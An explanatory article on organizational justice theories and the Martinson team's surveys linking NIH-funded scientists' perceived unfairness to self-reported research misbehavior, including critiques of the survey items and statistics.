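# Scientists' perceived organizational injustice and self-reported research misbehavior

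## What organizational justice and research misbehavior mean

Organizational justice is psychologists' term for how fairly people think an organization treats them. Research misbehavior is a broad term for what scientists do wrong in their work, from inventing data to ignoring the conditions of a grant. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has asked whether scientists who feel unfairly treated break more rules. *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), a report from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, found few studies of how the research environment affects integrity and relied on general theories of organizations instead. That same year, researchers surveyed US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* reported in 2006 that respondents who felt unfairly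 treated admitted to more misbehavior. The question has since become relevant to AI researchers, whose employers may check their work for dangers before it is released.

Suppose a psychologist wants to interview sixteen-year-olds about drug use. She needs approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). After three months, the board refuses in a two-line email because it thinks the participants are too vulnerable. Nobody on the board has asked her any questions, and a colleague got approval for a very similar study a year ago. She can write to the chair, appeal, redesign the study or give it up. She can also resubmit the proposal with a blander title and without the questions about drugs, then ask the teenagers those questions anyway.

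The refusal may have been right, for example if the colleague had parental consent and she did not. Organizational justice concerns what a scientist believes about her treatment, so she can feel a strong sense of injustice even when a decision is sound, or feel none when it is bad.

### Misconduct, questionable practices and misbehavior

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication (making up data), falsification (manipulating data or materials so that the research record is wrong) or plagiarism. The current definition is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule that applies to scientists with NIH funding. It excludes "honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in Report on Research Compliance (2024). The scientist must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and Bloomberg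 Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The definition also excludes authorship disputes and self-plagiarism, according to *Research Misconduct*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

Questionable research practices fall short of misconduct but can still damage research. The Scientist, a magazine for life scientists, reported that the NIH-funded scientists admitted to practices such as deleting outlying data points and keeping poor records. Some people find "questionable" too mild, and the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) uses "detrimental research practices" instead. The line between these practices and misconduct is blurred. A scientist who drops a contradictory data point may have a defensible reason or may be falsifying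 the record, and a survey answer does not show which.

Research misbehavior, as the surveys use the term, includes misconduct, questionable practices and breaches of research rules, such as the terms of a grant or the requirements for research on human subjects. The psychologist who slips her drug questions past the board is in the last group. She has not invented data or copied anyone's text, so she has not committed misconduct under the federal definition. A total score for misbehavior combines careless record keeping with deceiving a board, so a link between perceived unfairness and the total may not hold for every item.

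### Three kinds of perceived fairness

Psychologists usually divide organizational justice into three kinds of perceived fairness. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, such as grants, posts, pay or permission to publish. Procedural justice concerns how decisions are made. Interactional justice concerns personal treatment, including respect and the explanations given. The psychologist has a grievance of each kind: her colleague got approval and she did not, the board never heard her, and the email was curt and explained almost nothing.

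Each of these kinds of fairness is distinct from satisfaction with the result. In the 2012 handbook chapter *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt counts hundreds of studies in which people's sense of fairness differed from their satisfaction with what they got. Colquitt also describes a 1989 study by Robert Folger and Mary Konovsky that shows why it is useful to separate the kinds of fairness. Employees of a manufacturing plant answered questions about their latest pay rise. Their views of the procedure better predicted their commitment to the company and trust in their supervisor, while their views of the amount better predicted whether they were happy with their pay.

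Researchers measure justice by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. The hospital nurses in *A structural pathway from wage discrepancy to turnover intention among hospital nurses* rated five statements about outcomes, six about procedures and nine about personal treatment on a seven-point scale. Colquitt puts the typical correlation between distributive and procedural justice at 0.5 to 0.6 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one), and warns that this overlap makes the apparent weight of each kind vary from study to study. Researchers also disagree about the categories. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, counts respectful treatment as part of procedural justice, and *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* argues that employees mostly form one quick impression of unfairness without sorting it into kinds. A survey that finds an effect for procedural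 but not distributive injustice therefore deserves some caution.

The most widely used account of a fair procedure comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 proposed six criteria. *Breaking the silence*, a 2026 paper on mistreatment at work, lists them all. Applied to the refusal, they look like this:

- Consistency. The board should hold everyone to the same standard, this year and last. It passed her colleague's study and stopped hers.
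- Freedom from bias. No member should have a stake in the answer. She would have cause for complaint if one of them ran a rival project.
- Accuracy. The decision should rest on correct information. Her proposal put a school nurse in the room, and the email suggests that nobody noticed.
- Correctability. There should be some way to get a bad decision changed. The email mentions no appeal.
- Representativeness. The people whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Nobody asked her anything, and no board member works with teenagers.
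- Ethicality. The procedure should itself be decent. It would fail if the chair had passed her unpublished design to a competitor.

The board could correct all of these faults and still refuse, and she might then take the refusal fairly well. The oldest finding in the field, made by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s, is that people thought a dispute procedure was fairer when it let them argue their case, even if they lost, as Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) recount in *Procedural Context and Culture*.

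A poor showing on the list does not automatically make a person feel unjustly treated, however. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, describe a theory in which the person must first judge that things would have gone better some other way, that whoever is responsible could have acted differently, and that by some moral standard they should have. If the board shows that the law left it no choice, the second judgment no longer holds, and the theory predicts that the person will not feel unjustly treated. The theory had received little testing at the time. The paper reports better support for the idea that early information about an authority counts for more than later information. A scientist whose first encounter with a board went badly may judge its decisions by that experience for years.

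### Scoring effort-reward imbalance

The surveys of scientists used effort-reward imbalance, a measure from stress research, to assess distributive injustice. It compares the effort people say they put into work with the rewards they say they get. The medical sociologist Johannes Siegrist developed the idea to explain why some jobs make people ill. University Hospital Düsseldorf's *The ERI Model* describes the harmful condition as "high cost/low gain", a lack of reciprocity.

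Siegrist, Li and Montano (2014), in *Psychometric properties of the Effort-Reward Imbalance Questionnaire*, give the scoring. The short version has three statements about effort and seven about reward, and people answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Three of the reward statements are negative ("My job security is poor"), so the scorer flips those answers, turning a 4 into a 1 and a 3 into a 2. Adding up gives an effort score E between 3 and 12 and a reward score R between 7 and 28. With more than twice as many reward statements, a plain E/R would come out below 1 for almost everybody. The formula corrects for that:

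ER = k × E / R, where k = number of reward items / number of effort items = 7/3

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher strongly agrees that she is under constant time pressure (4), and agrees that she is often interrupted (3) and that her job has become more demanding (3). Her effort score is 10. For reward, she disagrees that her superior gives her the respect she deserves (2). She agrees that her promotion prospects are poor (3, reversed to 2) and that she expects a change for the worse (3, reversed to 2), and strongly agrees that her job is insecure (4, reversed to 1). She agrees that her prestige matches her achievements (3), but disagrees that her prospects (2) or salary (2) match them. Her reward score is 14.

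ER = 7/3 × 10/14 = 1.67

The correction gives the same number as dividing her average effort answer (3.33) by her average reward answer (2). A ratio of 1 means that a person reports equal effort and reward, and a ratio above 1 means more effort than reward. Siegrist and colleagues stress that 1 is not a clinically validated threshold. They recommend using the ratio as a continuous number or dividing the sample into groups, such as quarters.

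Somebody with a light workload (an effort score of 5) and the lowest possible reward score (7) also gets a ratio of 1.67, in what must be a very different job. The ratio also doesn't compare people's situations with anyone else's. The long version of the questionnaire includes the statement "I am treated unfairly at work", but the short one has nothing so direct, so a researcher who reads its score as injustice is making an inference. A hard-pressed postdoc may think her workload and rewards are fair for her career stage.

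The questionnaire has a separate scale for overcommitment, the inability to leave work alone, with statements such as "Work rarely lets me go". Martinson, Crain and colleagues later suggested, in *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity*, that overcommitment might change how strongly a scientist reacts to unfair treatment.

### Equity theory: restoring a balance

Three theories explain why unfairness might lead to rule-breaking. They come from the psychology of pay, criminology and the psychology of groups.

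J. Stacy Adams published equity theory in 1965. Adams proposed that people weigh what they get from a relationship (outcomes) against what they put in (inputs), and compare the result with somebody else's. They feel fairly treated when

own outcomes / own inputs = other's outcomes / other's inputs

Everything in this equation is a perception. In an example from Lumen Learning's *Process-Based Theories*, Marie earns $10 an hour after six months of loyal work and learns that Spencer, a new hire, will get $14. She thinks this is unfair, but someone else might think it is fair because Spencer has computer skills. Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* notes that people can also compare themselves with their own past.

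People find an unequal comparison unpleasant and try to remove the inequality. They can put in less, get more out, persuade themselves that the other person deserves more, compare themselves with somebody else, or leave. A scientist who thinks a rival has had more grants for the same work can put in less by keeping sloppy records and skipping checks, or get more out by dropping awkward data to publish a better paper. So the theory predicts that scientists who see themselves as under-rewarded compared with their peers will misbehave in ways that save effort or bring a reward.

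Cropanzano and colleagues report two long-standing criticisms of equity theory. It ignores procedures, and it is of little use for predicting what a person will do. For example, padding a CV and moving to another university would both restore the balance, and the equation gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Strain theory: from grievance to anger

Criminologists had long held that people turn to crime when they cannot reach the goals their society sets them. Agnew (1992), in *Foundation for a General Strain Theory of Crime and Delinquency*, widened the idea to cover any relationship in which people are not treated as they want to be. Such strain takes three forms: failing to get something one values, losing something one values, or having something bad inflicted. It produces negative emotions, above all anger. Anger creates pressure to act, and one way to act is to break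 the rules, whether to end the strain, take revenge or feel better.

Most people under strain commit no crime, so strain theorists need to explain which strains are likely to lead to it. In *Building on the Foundation of General Strain Theory*, Agnew (2001) argued that strain is more likely to lead to crime when the person sees it as unjust, sees it as large, faces little social control, and has some pressure or incentive to respond with crime. On these grounds, failure to achieve educational or occupational success, the strain earlier theorists cared about most, should have little or no relation to crime. For scientists, this implies that losing a grant or having a stalled career should not do much by itself to increase misbehavior. Losing the grant to a panel that looks rigged should increase it a lot more, particularly where nobody checks the scientist's work.

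Strain theory has some support as an explanation of delinquency, its intended subject. *Perceived injustice and delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2012) found that perceived injustice promoted delinquency and that anger about the situation mediated the effect. Other tests have had mixed results, both on what negative emotions lead to and on what determines whether people turn to crime or cope in ordinary ways. In *Evening the Score*, a dissertation that joined strain theory to the three kinds of justice, Scheuerman (2011) observed that nobody yet knew how the kinds combine. Delinquency also differs greatly from misbehavior by a tenured biologist, who has far more to lose and may break rules using only a spreadsheet.

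### The group-value account: what unfairness tells people about their standing

Thibaut and Walker's disputants cared about being heard even when it did not help them win, which makes no sense if people want fair procedures only to get better outcomes. In 1988, E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler explained this by proposing that people draw part of their sense of worth from the groups they belong to, and judge their standing in a group by how its authorities behave.

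Lind and colleagues name three signals that people look for: whether the authority cares about their needs and is trying to be fair (trust in benevolence), whether it treats them with the dignity due to a full member (status recognition), and whether it decides on the facts (neutrality). People who get good signals conclude that they are respected members of a group worth being proud of, and *Understanding Why the Justice of Group Procedures Matters* reports four studies with evidence for this step. People who get bad signals conclude that they are second-class members. Tyler and Steven Blader extended the argument in 2003 with their group engagement model, in which people whose standing has suffered withdraw from the group and let go of its values and norms. For a scientist, those norms include the rules of research.

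To test the role of the signals, Lind and colleagues had 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recall a recent dispute, and then had American and Japanese students rate ways of settling a hypothetical one. Students who felt heard thought the procedure was fairer, and the three signals appeared to explain this. Trust in benevolence mattered more when a third party handled the dispute than when the two sides settled it themselves. They had expected this because people have more reason to worry about ill will when somebody else holds the power. An ethics board also holds power, although it isn't a mediator, so a scientist's belief that its members mean well may matter a lot.

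Some people should care more about the signals than others. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, surveyed members of four ethnically based unions at a public-sector employer and analyzed 221 accounts of conflict with a supervisor of another ethnicity. Among employees who identified strongly with the employer, good treatment predicted willingness to accept the supervisor's decision about twice as strongly as a favorable outcome did (standardized coefficients of 0.54 and 0.26). Among those who identified weakly, the outcome was the stronger predictor (0.42, against 0.32 for treatment). The evidence is modest, since only 29% of the people approached returned the survey and every measure came from the same questionnaire. In predicting willingness to accept the decision, the weight of outcomes differed statistically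 significantly between the two groups, but the weight of treatment did not.

On this account, the scientists most likely to misbehave are those who cared about their institution and then felt it treated them with contempt. They would neglect its rules because they no longer feel part of the group, even if they gain nothing by it. Taken together with the results of Huo and colleagues, the account also suggests that unfair treatment gradually weakens scientists' identification with their institution, and that they then start to care mainly about whether they get what they want. By then, a more courteous board might make little difference to them.

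### Where the theories part ways

All three theories predict trouble if the board both refuses the psychologist and insults her. Their predictions differ when the outcome is good but the treatment is bad, or the reverse. The entries below are inferences from the theories, which were not developed with ethics boards in mind.

| Situation | Equity theory | Strain theory | Group-value account |
|---|---|---|---|
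| The board hears her fully and politely, then refuses. Her colleague has approval. | She is worse off than her colleague and will try to even things up. | Little risk, if she accepts that the refusal was just. | Little risk if she identifies with the university, more if she does not. |
| The board is rude and arbitrary, then approves the study. | No reason to misbehave. | Anger, and some risk of retaliation if nobody is watching. | Weaker attachment, and less care for the board's rules in later studies. |
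| Everyone in her department works long hours for poor pay. | Little risk, unless she compares herself with people elsewhere. | Little risk, unless she blames somebody for an injustice. | Little risk, if the department treats her with respect. |

The last row shows a difficulty with using effort-reward imbalance to measure injustice. Everyone in the department would score high on imbalance, but none of the theories gives a firm reason to expect misbehavior there.

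The three theories also predict different kinds of misbehavior: acts that benefit the scientist under equity theory, acts that retaliate or bring relief under strain theory, and carelessness under the group-value account. A survey that reports only a correlation between perceived unfairness and total misbehavior fits all three equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need to examine each kind of misbehavior separately and measure anger, identification with the institution and the comparisons people make.

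### Open and covert responses

Evasion means covertly avoiding or misleading a review. The psychologist evades the board if she resubmits under a blander title and asks the forbidden questions anyway, or if she starts interviewing before it has answered. She does not evade it by complaining to the dean, appealing or resigning, however angrily, because the board can see what she is doing and respond. Taking the study to a more lenient board at a partner university is evasion only if she hides the refusal from that board.

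Studies of how people react to injustice do not always make this distinction. In *Organizational Injustice and Police Misconduct*, Reynolds and Helfers divided the "defiance" of police officers who felt unfairly treated into three forms, one of which was using departmental rules, policies or laws against the administration. An officer who files a grievance is using the kind of appeal that Leventhal's criterion of correctability calls for. Felt unfairness might therefore be associated with more defiance in this broad sense but not with more evasion.

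The theories also do little to predict whether a scientist who feels unfairly treated will break rules covertly or respond in another way. Leaving the university restores equity as well as cheating does. Agnew allows that people cope with strain in many ways, only some of them criminal, and the withdrawal that Tyler and Blader describe could lead someone to resign. Covert rule-breaking therefore depends on other conditions. Agnew lists two possible ones, weak social control and an incentive to break the rule. A third is that the scientist sees no appeal worth making. Predicting evasion requires evidence about these conditions as well as about how unfair people feel the review is.

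A hazard review is an internal check that an organization makes before research is published or released, to see whether the research could help someone cause harm. An ethics board instead looks mainly at what a study may do to its participants.

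## The 2002 survey of NIH-funded scientists

Before 2002, estimates of how often scientists break rules came from confirmed cases of misconduct, scientists' reports about their colleagues, or surveys of small, unrepresentative groups. The estimates for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism ranged from 1% to 2%. In *Scientists behaving badly*, a 2005 commentary in Nature, Martinson, Anderson and de Vries published the first figures from large random samples of US scientists reporting on their own conduct. A year later, they and Crain used the same survey to examine whether scientists who felt unfairly treated had misbehaved more.

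In 2002 the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) proposed a survey of conduct that can damage research without meeting the federal definition of misconduct. The Association of American Medical Colleges and the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology objected, and Martinson and colleagues thought a valuable opportunity had been wasted. They carried out their own survey at around the same time, independently of the proposal, with money from a joint research program of ORI and the NIH.

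### Who received the questionnaire

The team drew both samples at random from NIH databases. The mid-career scientists had received their first R01, the NIH's research-project grant, between 1999 and 2001. The early-career scientists were postdoctoral trainees whom the NIH had supported in 2000 or 2001 through an individual or institutional award.

| | Mid-career | Early-career |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires mailed | 3,600 | 4,160 |
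| Questionnaires deliverable | 3,409 | 3,475 |
| Usable replies | 1,768 | 1,479 |
| Response rate (of those deliverable) | 52% | 43% |
| Average age | 44 | 35 |
| Position | 51% associate professor or higher | 58% postdoctoral fellow |

The response rates are typical for a mail survey of professionals; the average for physicians is 54%. The team never linked answers to names. They still suspected that misbehaving scientists were less likely to reply and that some respondents underreported their misbehavior, so they regarded their figures as conservative.

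The choice of samples matters at least as much as the response rate for the question of injustice. Everyone in both groups had recently received NIH support, so the mid-career sample excluded scientists who had applied for grants for years without success and who have the most obvious reason to think that science distributes its rewards unfairly. This exclusion probably narrows the range of grievance, which tends to weaken any correlation with misbehavior, and it leaves open how rejected applicants behave.

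A survey of working scientists also tends to miss people who have left science, including any who quit in response to unfair treatment. About one in six early-career questionnaires was undeliverable, compared with one in nineteen in the mid-career group. Postdocs move often, but some of those the team failed to reach may have given up research.

### Where the list of misbehaviors came from

Instead of starting from the federal definition, the team held six focus groups with 51 scientists from several top-tier research universities and asked which misbehaviors worried them most. According to *Americans love competition*, a 2006 Newswise press release, the scientists' concerns fell into four categories: the meaning of data, the rules of science, life with colleagues, and the pressures of production. Examples included deciding what to do when one's own results cannot be duplicated, and manipulating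 the review system. De Vries said the team was a little surprised at first to hear scientists describe such things as routine, but kept hearing the same stories.

Some of the scientists complained about the rules themselves. *Scientists say rules and pressures to produce lead to everyday misbehaviors*, a news report on the focus groups, includes one scientist's example of a senseless rule. Half the physicians in a department prescribed one headache drug and half prescribed another, and they decided to find out which worked better. The ethics board required informed consent from every patient, even though the doctors were already prescribing both drugs. De Vries commented that breaking a rule is sometimes more ethical than following it. Scientists who think this way may admit to breaking a rule without believing they did anything wrong.

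To separate serious offenses from lesser ones, the researchers then consulted six compliance officers, the staff who check that an institution follows research rules, at five major research universities and one independent research organization. Each officer judged how likely each behavior, if discovered, was to get a scientist into trouble with the institution or the federal government. For ten behaviors, all six officers thought a sanction likely and at least four thought it very likely. The survey's best-known figure is based on these "top ten" behaviors.

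### What the scientists admitted

Respondents answered yes or no to whether they had engaged in each behavior in the past three years. Thirty-three percent said yes to at least one of the top ten. They did not report how often, so a scientist who left out one contradictory result in 2000 would give the same answer as one who did so in every paper.

The table combines rates from Dagani's 2005 Chemical & Engineering News article *Naughty Scientists*, a critical letter by S. Gaylen Bradley (discussed below), and The Scientist's coverage of another 2006 paper from the same survey. The head counts are approximate and assume that all 3,247 respondents answered every question.

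| Behavior in the past three years | Admitted it | Approximate number of people | In the top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder | 15.5% | 500 | Yes |
| Overlooking others' flawed data or questionable interpretation | 12.5% | 410 | Yes |
| Circumventing certain minor human-subject requirements | 7.6% | 250 | Yes |
| Failing to present data that contradict one's own earlier research | 6.0% | 195 | Yes |
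| Using someone's ideas without permission or due credit | 1.4% | 45 | Yes |
| Potentially questionable relationships with students, subjects or clients | 1.4% | 45 | Yes |
| Ignoring major human-subject rules | 0.3% | 10 | Yes |
| Falsifying or "cooking" data | 0.3% | 10 | Yes |
| Failing to follow the rules of a research grant | 51.7% | 1,680 | No |
| Ignoring minor laboratory safety rules | 36.1% | 1,170 | No |
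| Keeping inadequate records | 27.5% | 890 | No |
| Dropping data points on a gut feeling that they were wrong | 15.3% | 500 | No |
| Inappropriately assigning authorship | 10.0% | 325 | No |

The rates for falsification and for using others' ideas are no higher than the older estimates of 1% to 2%. Martinson and colleagues concluded that everyday misbehavior threatens science more than headline-making fraud does. The survey supports the claim that everyday misbehavior is more common, but that does not make it the greater threat, because one invented dataset in an influential paper could do more damage than hundreds of untidy notebooks. The survey did not measure harm, and Dagani pointed out that it does not show whether these behaviors have significantly hurt science.

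Sanctions are also an imperfect guide to harm. Dropping data points on a gut feeling can directly distort a result, yet it fell outside the top ten. Compliance officers know which behaviors lead to sanctions, and scientists are seldom sanctioned for a private decision about an outlier.

The two survey items on human-subject requirements come closest to describing evasion of an ethics board. About 25 times as many scientists admitted circumventing minor requirements as admitted ignoring major ones. Both rates understate how common the behavior is among scientists who study people, because the samples came from all NIH-funded research, and scientists who work only with mice or cell cultures have no such requirements to circumvent. If half the respondents did research on people, the 7.6% who admitted circumventing minor requirements would make up about 15% of that half. Neither item separates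 covert evasion from carelessness. A researcher who forgets to renew an approval and one who hides a questionnaire from the board might both answer yes to the item on minor requirements.

### Why mid-career scientists admitted more

Among mid-career scientists, 38% admitted to at least one of the top ten behaviors, compared with 28% of early-career scientists. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Martinson and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 36.34, and anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 13 percentage points. Wherever the two groups differed significantly on a single behavior, the mid-career rate was higher.

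The researchers offered several explanations without choosing between them. Over a career, scientists may get more opportunities to misbehave and become more confident that they won't be caught. The older group may have trained when standards were different. Or the younger scientists may have misbehaved just as much but admitted less because their jobs were less secure.

Differences in opportunity probably explain part of the gap. The most common item in the top ten involves pressure from a funding source, and a postdoc on someone else's grant may never deal with a funder. The gap is therefore weak evidence that scientists become less honest as they get older. It also does not support the idea that the least secure scientists misbehave most, although insecurity had a different role in the 2006 analysis.

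### Bradley's objection

Bradley, of Penn State University's College of Medicine, argued that each of the four most common items in the top ten covers acceptable conduct as well as misconduct. The argument appeared in a letter with the same title as the commentary, the American Society of Microbiology's *Scientists Behaving Badly*.

The funding item has the most serious problem because it combines changing a study's design or methodology with changing its results. Agencies such as the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration often insist on particular methods, and Bradley asked whether yielding to scientific criticism is bad behavior. A scientist who added a control group because the NIH required one could truthfully answer yes, as could one who deleted an unwelcome finding because a drug company objected.

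Bradley asked whose flawed data or questionable interpretation scientists were overlooking. Ignoring a co-author's bad data is serious, but a scientist who finds a doubtful interpretation in another laboratory's paper has no clear duty to act. Scientists also disagree legitimately about interpretation, and the federal definition of misconduct excludes differences of opinion. On data that contradict earlier work, Bradley noted that exploratory research often produces contradictory leads, from which an investigator picks the one that gives reproducible results.

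The objection to the human-subject item is the most relevant to evasion. US ethics boards exempt some studies, give others an expedited review and send the rest to full review. Bradley argued that these categories have no well-defined boundaries, and that an investigator and the head of a board may disagree about what counts as minor. Under the item's wording, the psychologist who asks teenagers about drugs after her board has refused permission decides for herself whether her violation is minor. She may think a few extra questions are minor, while the board would probably call them a major violation.

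The word "circumventing," however, makes scientists who did nothing wrong less likely to answer yes. A scientist who filed a survey as exempt in good faith would hardly describe that as circumventing a requirement. The funding item uses the neutral word "changing," so an innocent respondent has much less reason to answer no.

Of the 33% of scientists who admitted to at least one item in the top ten, more than three quarters admitted only to the four items Bradley disputed. Each of the other six items had a rate below 2%, and these rates add up to at most about 7%, so no more than about 7% of scientists could have admitted to any of the six.

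Dagani reported the same criticism from other commentators, and Martinson partly agreed with it. In *Study Charts Science's Ethical Swamplands*, a news report on the survey, Martinson cautioned that many of the acts can be interpreted in different ways and that the result does not necessarily mean a third of the scientists are guilty of misconduct.

Bradley also complained that the researchers seemed to have invented their own moral criteria. Their method of building the list answers that complaint fairly well. Scientists in the focus groups supplied the behaviors, and six compliance officers, who had no part in the study's argument, identified the ones likely to bring sanctions. The panel was small, but the officers agreed unanimously on all ten.

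The officers' ratings do not show what respondents had in mind when they answered yes. An officer who reads about a scientist changing a study under pressure from a funder presumably imagines a company pressuring a researcher, and rates that as sanctionable. No officer would punish a scientist for adopting a method the NIH required. The ratings establish that the bad version of each act is serious, but not how many of the roughly 500 people who said yes had done the bad version. Bradley did not know either, and showed only that some yes answers could be innocent. The researchers could have found out by splitting the funding item into two questions, one about methods and one about results, or by asking some respondents to describe what they did.

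### The 2006 paper: adding perceived injustice

Near the end of their 2005 commentary, Martinson and colleagues briefly reported that unpublished analyses showed significant associations between misbehavior and perceived inequities in how science distributes resources. They were thinking of the competition for research posts, graduate students, journal pages and grants, and of the peer review that decides much of it. Earlier discussions had blamed "bad apples" or the individual laboratory, but Martinson and colleagues wanted to look at the wider system. The full analysis followed in *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors*.

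The paper tested three hypotheses. The first two were that scientists who perceive more distributive injustice are more likely to misbehave, and that the same is true of procedural injustice. The third was that the link between injustice and misbehavior is stronger among scientists whose identity injustice threatens, such as those not yet established. The hypotheses drew on organizational justice research and strain theory.

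The researchers measured distributive injustice using Siegrist's model of effort-reward imbalance. Their paper appears in Uniklinik Düsseldorf's *Other outcomes*, a list of studies that used the model, alongside research on migraine, delayed pregnancy and suicidal thoughts in adolescents. The measure is an awkward fit for their argument because its statements concern a person's own job, while the argument concerns how science as a whole allocates grants, posts and journal space. A postdoc with a demanding supervisor and a modest salary may score high on imbalance and still think the NIH distributes its grants fairly.

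To measure procedural injustice, the researchers asked about the fairness of decision-making in science. In *Reflexive Behaviour*, a survey of astronomers, Heuritsch (2021) adapted their statements to resource allocation, peer review, grant applications and applications for telescope time. Heuritsch added two questions about each process, one on luck and one on improper favoritism, which suggests that the original statements covered neither directly. That would be a gap, since freedom from bias is one of Leventhal's six criteria for a fair procedure.

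The paper did not treat interactional justice as a separate kind of justice, so it cannot show whether refusing a request rudely or without explanation leads to more misbehavior than refusing it courteously.

Distributive and procedural injustice were both positively associated with misbehavior, as the first two hypotheses predicted. Lila Guterman of the Chronicle of Higher Education, whose report appears in *Would Scientists Lie?* (Mohler, 2006), reported that injustice in the distribution of rewards mattered most. That ranking deserves caution because the two kinds of perceived fairness overlap considerably.

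About ten people in the survey admitted to falsifying data. The link between perceived injustice and misbehavior is a statistical pattern across thousands of questionnaires and does not come from scientists explaining why they broke a rule. The survey therefore supports neither part of the summary by Mohler, a blogger, who took the findings to show that a large percentage of scientists admit to fabricating or manipulating data and that they do so because they feel wronged.

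### How the wording affects the link with injustice

Bradley's letter dealt with the 33%, but the ambiguity he described also affects the 2006 result. If innocent answers were scattered at random, they would only add noise, making the measured link between injustice and misbehavior weaker than the true one, but they may not be random.

The two most common items in the top ten can record events that also make a scientist feel that science is unfair. A scientist whose funder insists on a cheaper design that she thinks is worse might make the change, resent it, and answer yes to the funding item. If she also reports on the same questionnaire that science allocates its resources unfairly, she contributes to the correlation without having misbehaved. Another scientist might notice that a rival's celebrated paper rests on poor data and say nothing. He would answer yes to overlooking others' flawed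 data, and he may well think it unfair that the rival gets the grants. Because these two items are so common, anything that affects them will have a large effect on a total score.

Too few people admitted to the unambiguous items for a researcher to rely on those alone. Suppose the researcher divides the sample into equal halves by how much injustice people perceive. If about ten people falsified data, nine of them would have to be in the half that perceives more injustice for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If about 45 used someone's ideas without credit, at least 30 would have to be in that half, twice as many as in the other. For the funding item, rates of roughly 17% in that half and 14% in the other would be enough.

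A survey of this size can therefore detect a modest link with injustice only for the common behaviors, most of which are ambiguous or relatively minor. The 2006 result is equally consistent with aggrieved scientists falsifying more data and with no difference. Evading minor human-subject requirements was less frequent than the common behaviors but more frequent than the rare ones. With about 250 people admitting to it, a difference between rates of around 8.5% and 6.7% in the two halves of the sample would be distinguishable from chance. That comparison would be more informative about evasion of review than any total score.

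### Did injustice matter more to scientists with more to lose?

The researchers said their third hypothesis held. De Vries told the Chronicle that the correlation was stronger for scientists whose "scientific identity is vulnerable", and the report gave younger researchers and women in male-dominated fields as examples. Heuritsch likewise summarizes the paper as evidence of a link that is strongest among researchers whose careers are at stake. The paper's abstract reports the associations for distributive and procedural injustice but omits this finding, which is a reason to treat it as secondary.

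At first sight the result seems to clash with the figures from 2005, in which early-career scientists admitted to less misbehavior. It need not, because the third hypothesis concerns how much misbehavior rises with perceived injustice and not how much there is overall. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| | Feel fairly treated | Feel unfairly treated | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
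| Mid-career | 36% | 40% | 38% | 4 points |
| Early-career | 22% | 34% | 28% | 12 points |

The averages match the real ones if half of each group feels unfairly treated. The younger scientists misbehave less in both columns, but perceived injustice makes a difference of 12 points for them and only 4 for the older scientists. The third hypothesis predicts that the difference is larger for the younger scientists, as it is here by 8 points.

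A gap of this kind is harder to measure than either difference alone because it includes the sampling error of both. In the example, the 8-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points either way, so even a threefold contrast would only just be distinguishable from chance. The margin would be even wider for women in male-dominated fields, who are a much smaller group.

If the pattern is real, threatened identity is one of several possible explanations. Junior scientists might respond to injustice covertly because they have fewer safe ways to respond openly, whether or not the injustice threatens their identity. A postdoc who believes her supervisor has taken credit for her work may see a complaint as too dangerous because she depends on that supervisor for her next job, while a tenured professor with a similar grievance can write to the dean. Effort-reward imbalance could also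 mean different things at different career stages. A low score for job security describes a real threat to a postdoc on a two-year contract but little threat to a tenured professor.

The researchers cautioned that ethics training at individual institutions may not be enough. They called on journal editors, peer reviewers and leaders of professional societies to judge work fairly and to reward merit rather than a project's glamour or the size of its grant. This advice assumes that fairer treatment would reduce misbehavior, which a single survey measuring both at the same time cannot establish. The advice also addresses the whole system of rewards in science, and the paper offers universities little guidance on how their ethics boards should communicate a refusal.

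## The 2006–2007 survey of faculty at fifty universities

The 2002 survey covered only scientists with recent NIH support. Its questions covered their own jobs and science in general, but not the particular organizations that make decisions about them. In 2006 and 2007, the same team addressed both limits by mailing a second survey to 5,000 randomly selected faculty members in biomedical and social science departments at 50 top-tier US research universities. Martinson and colleagues published the main results in 2010 in *The Importance of Organizational Justice in Ensuring Research Integrity*. Faculty who thought their workplace treated them fairly reported less misbehavior and misconduct, and more of what the researchers called "ideal" behavior.

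### The grant that planned the study

The team planned the survey before its 2006 paper on injustice appeared. According to Grantome (2005), a database of research grants, the NIH's neurology institute funded the project from September 2005 to July 2007, with $225,000 for the first year. The money went to the HealthPartners Research Foundation in Minneapolis.

According to the grant summary, scientists will show "corrective responses", such as misbehavior in research, when they believe that decisions about resources are unfair, and will be more likely to meet the highest standards of integrity when they believe the decisions are fair. The word "corrective" suggests equity theory, in which people act to restore a balance. But the grant was about procedural justice, which equity theory ignores, so the hypothesis combines a grievance about how decisions are made with a response that equity theory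 attributes to unfair outcomes.

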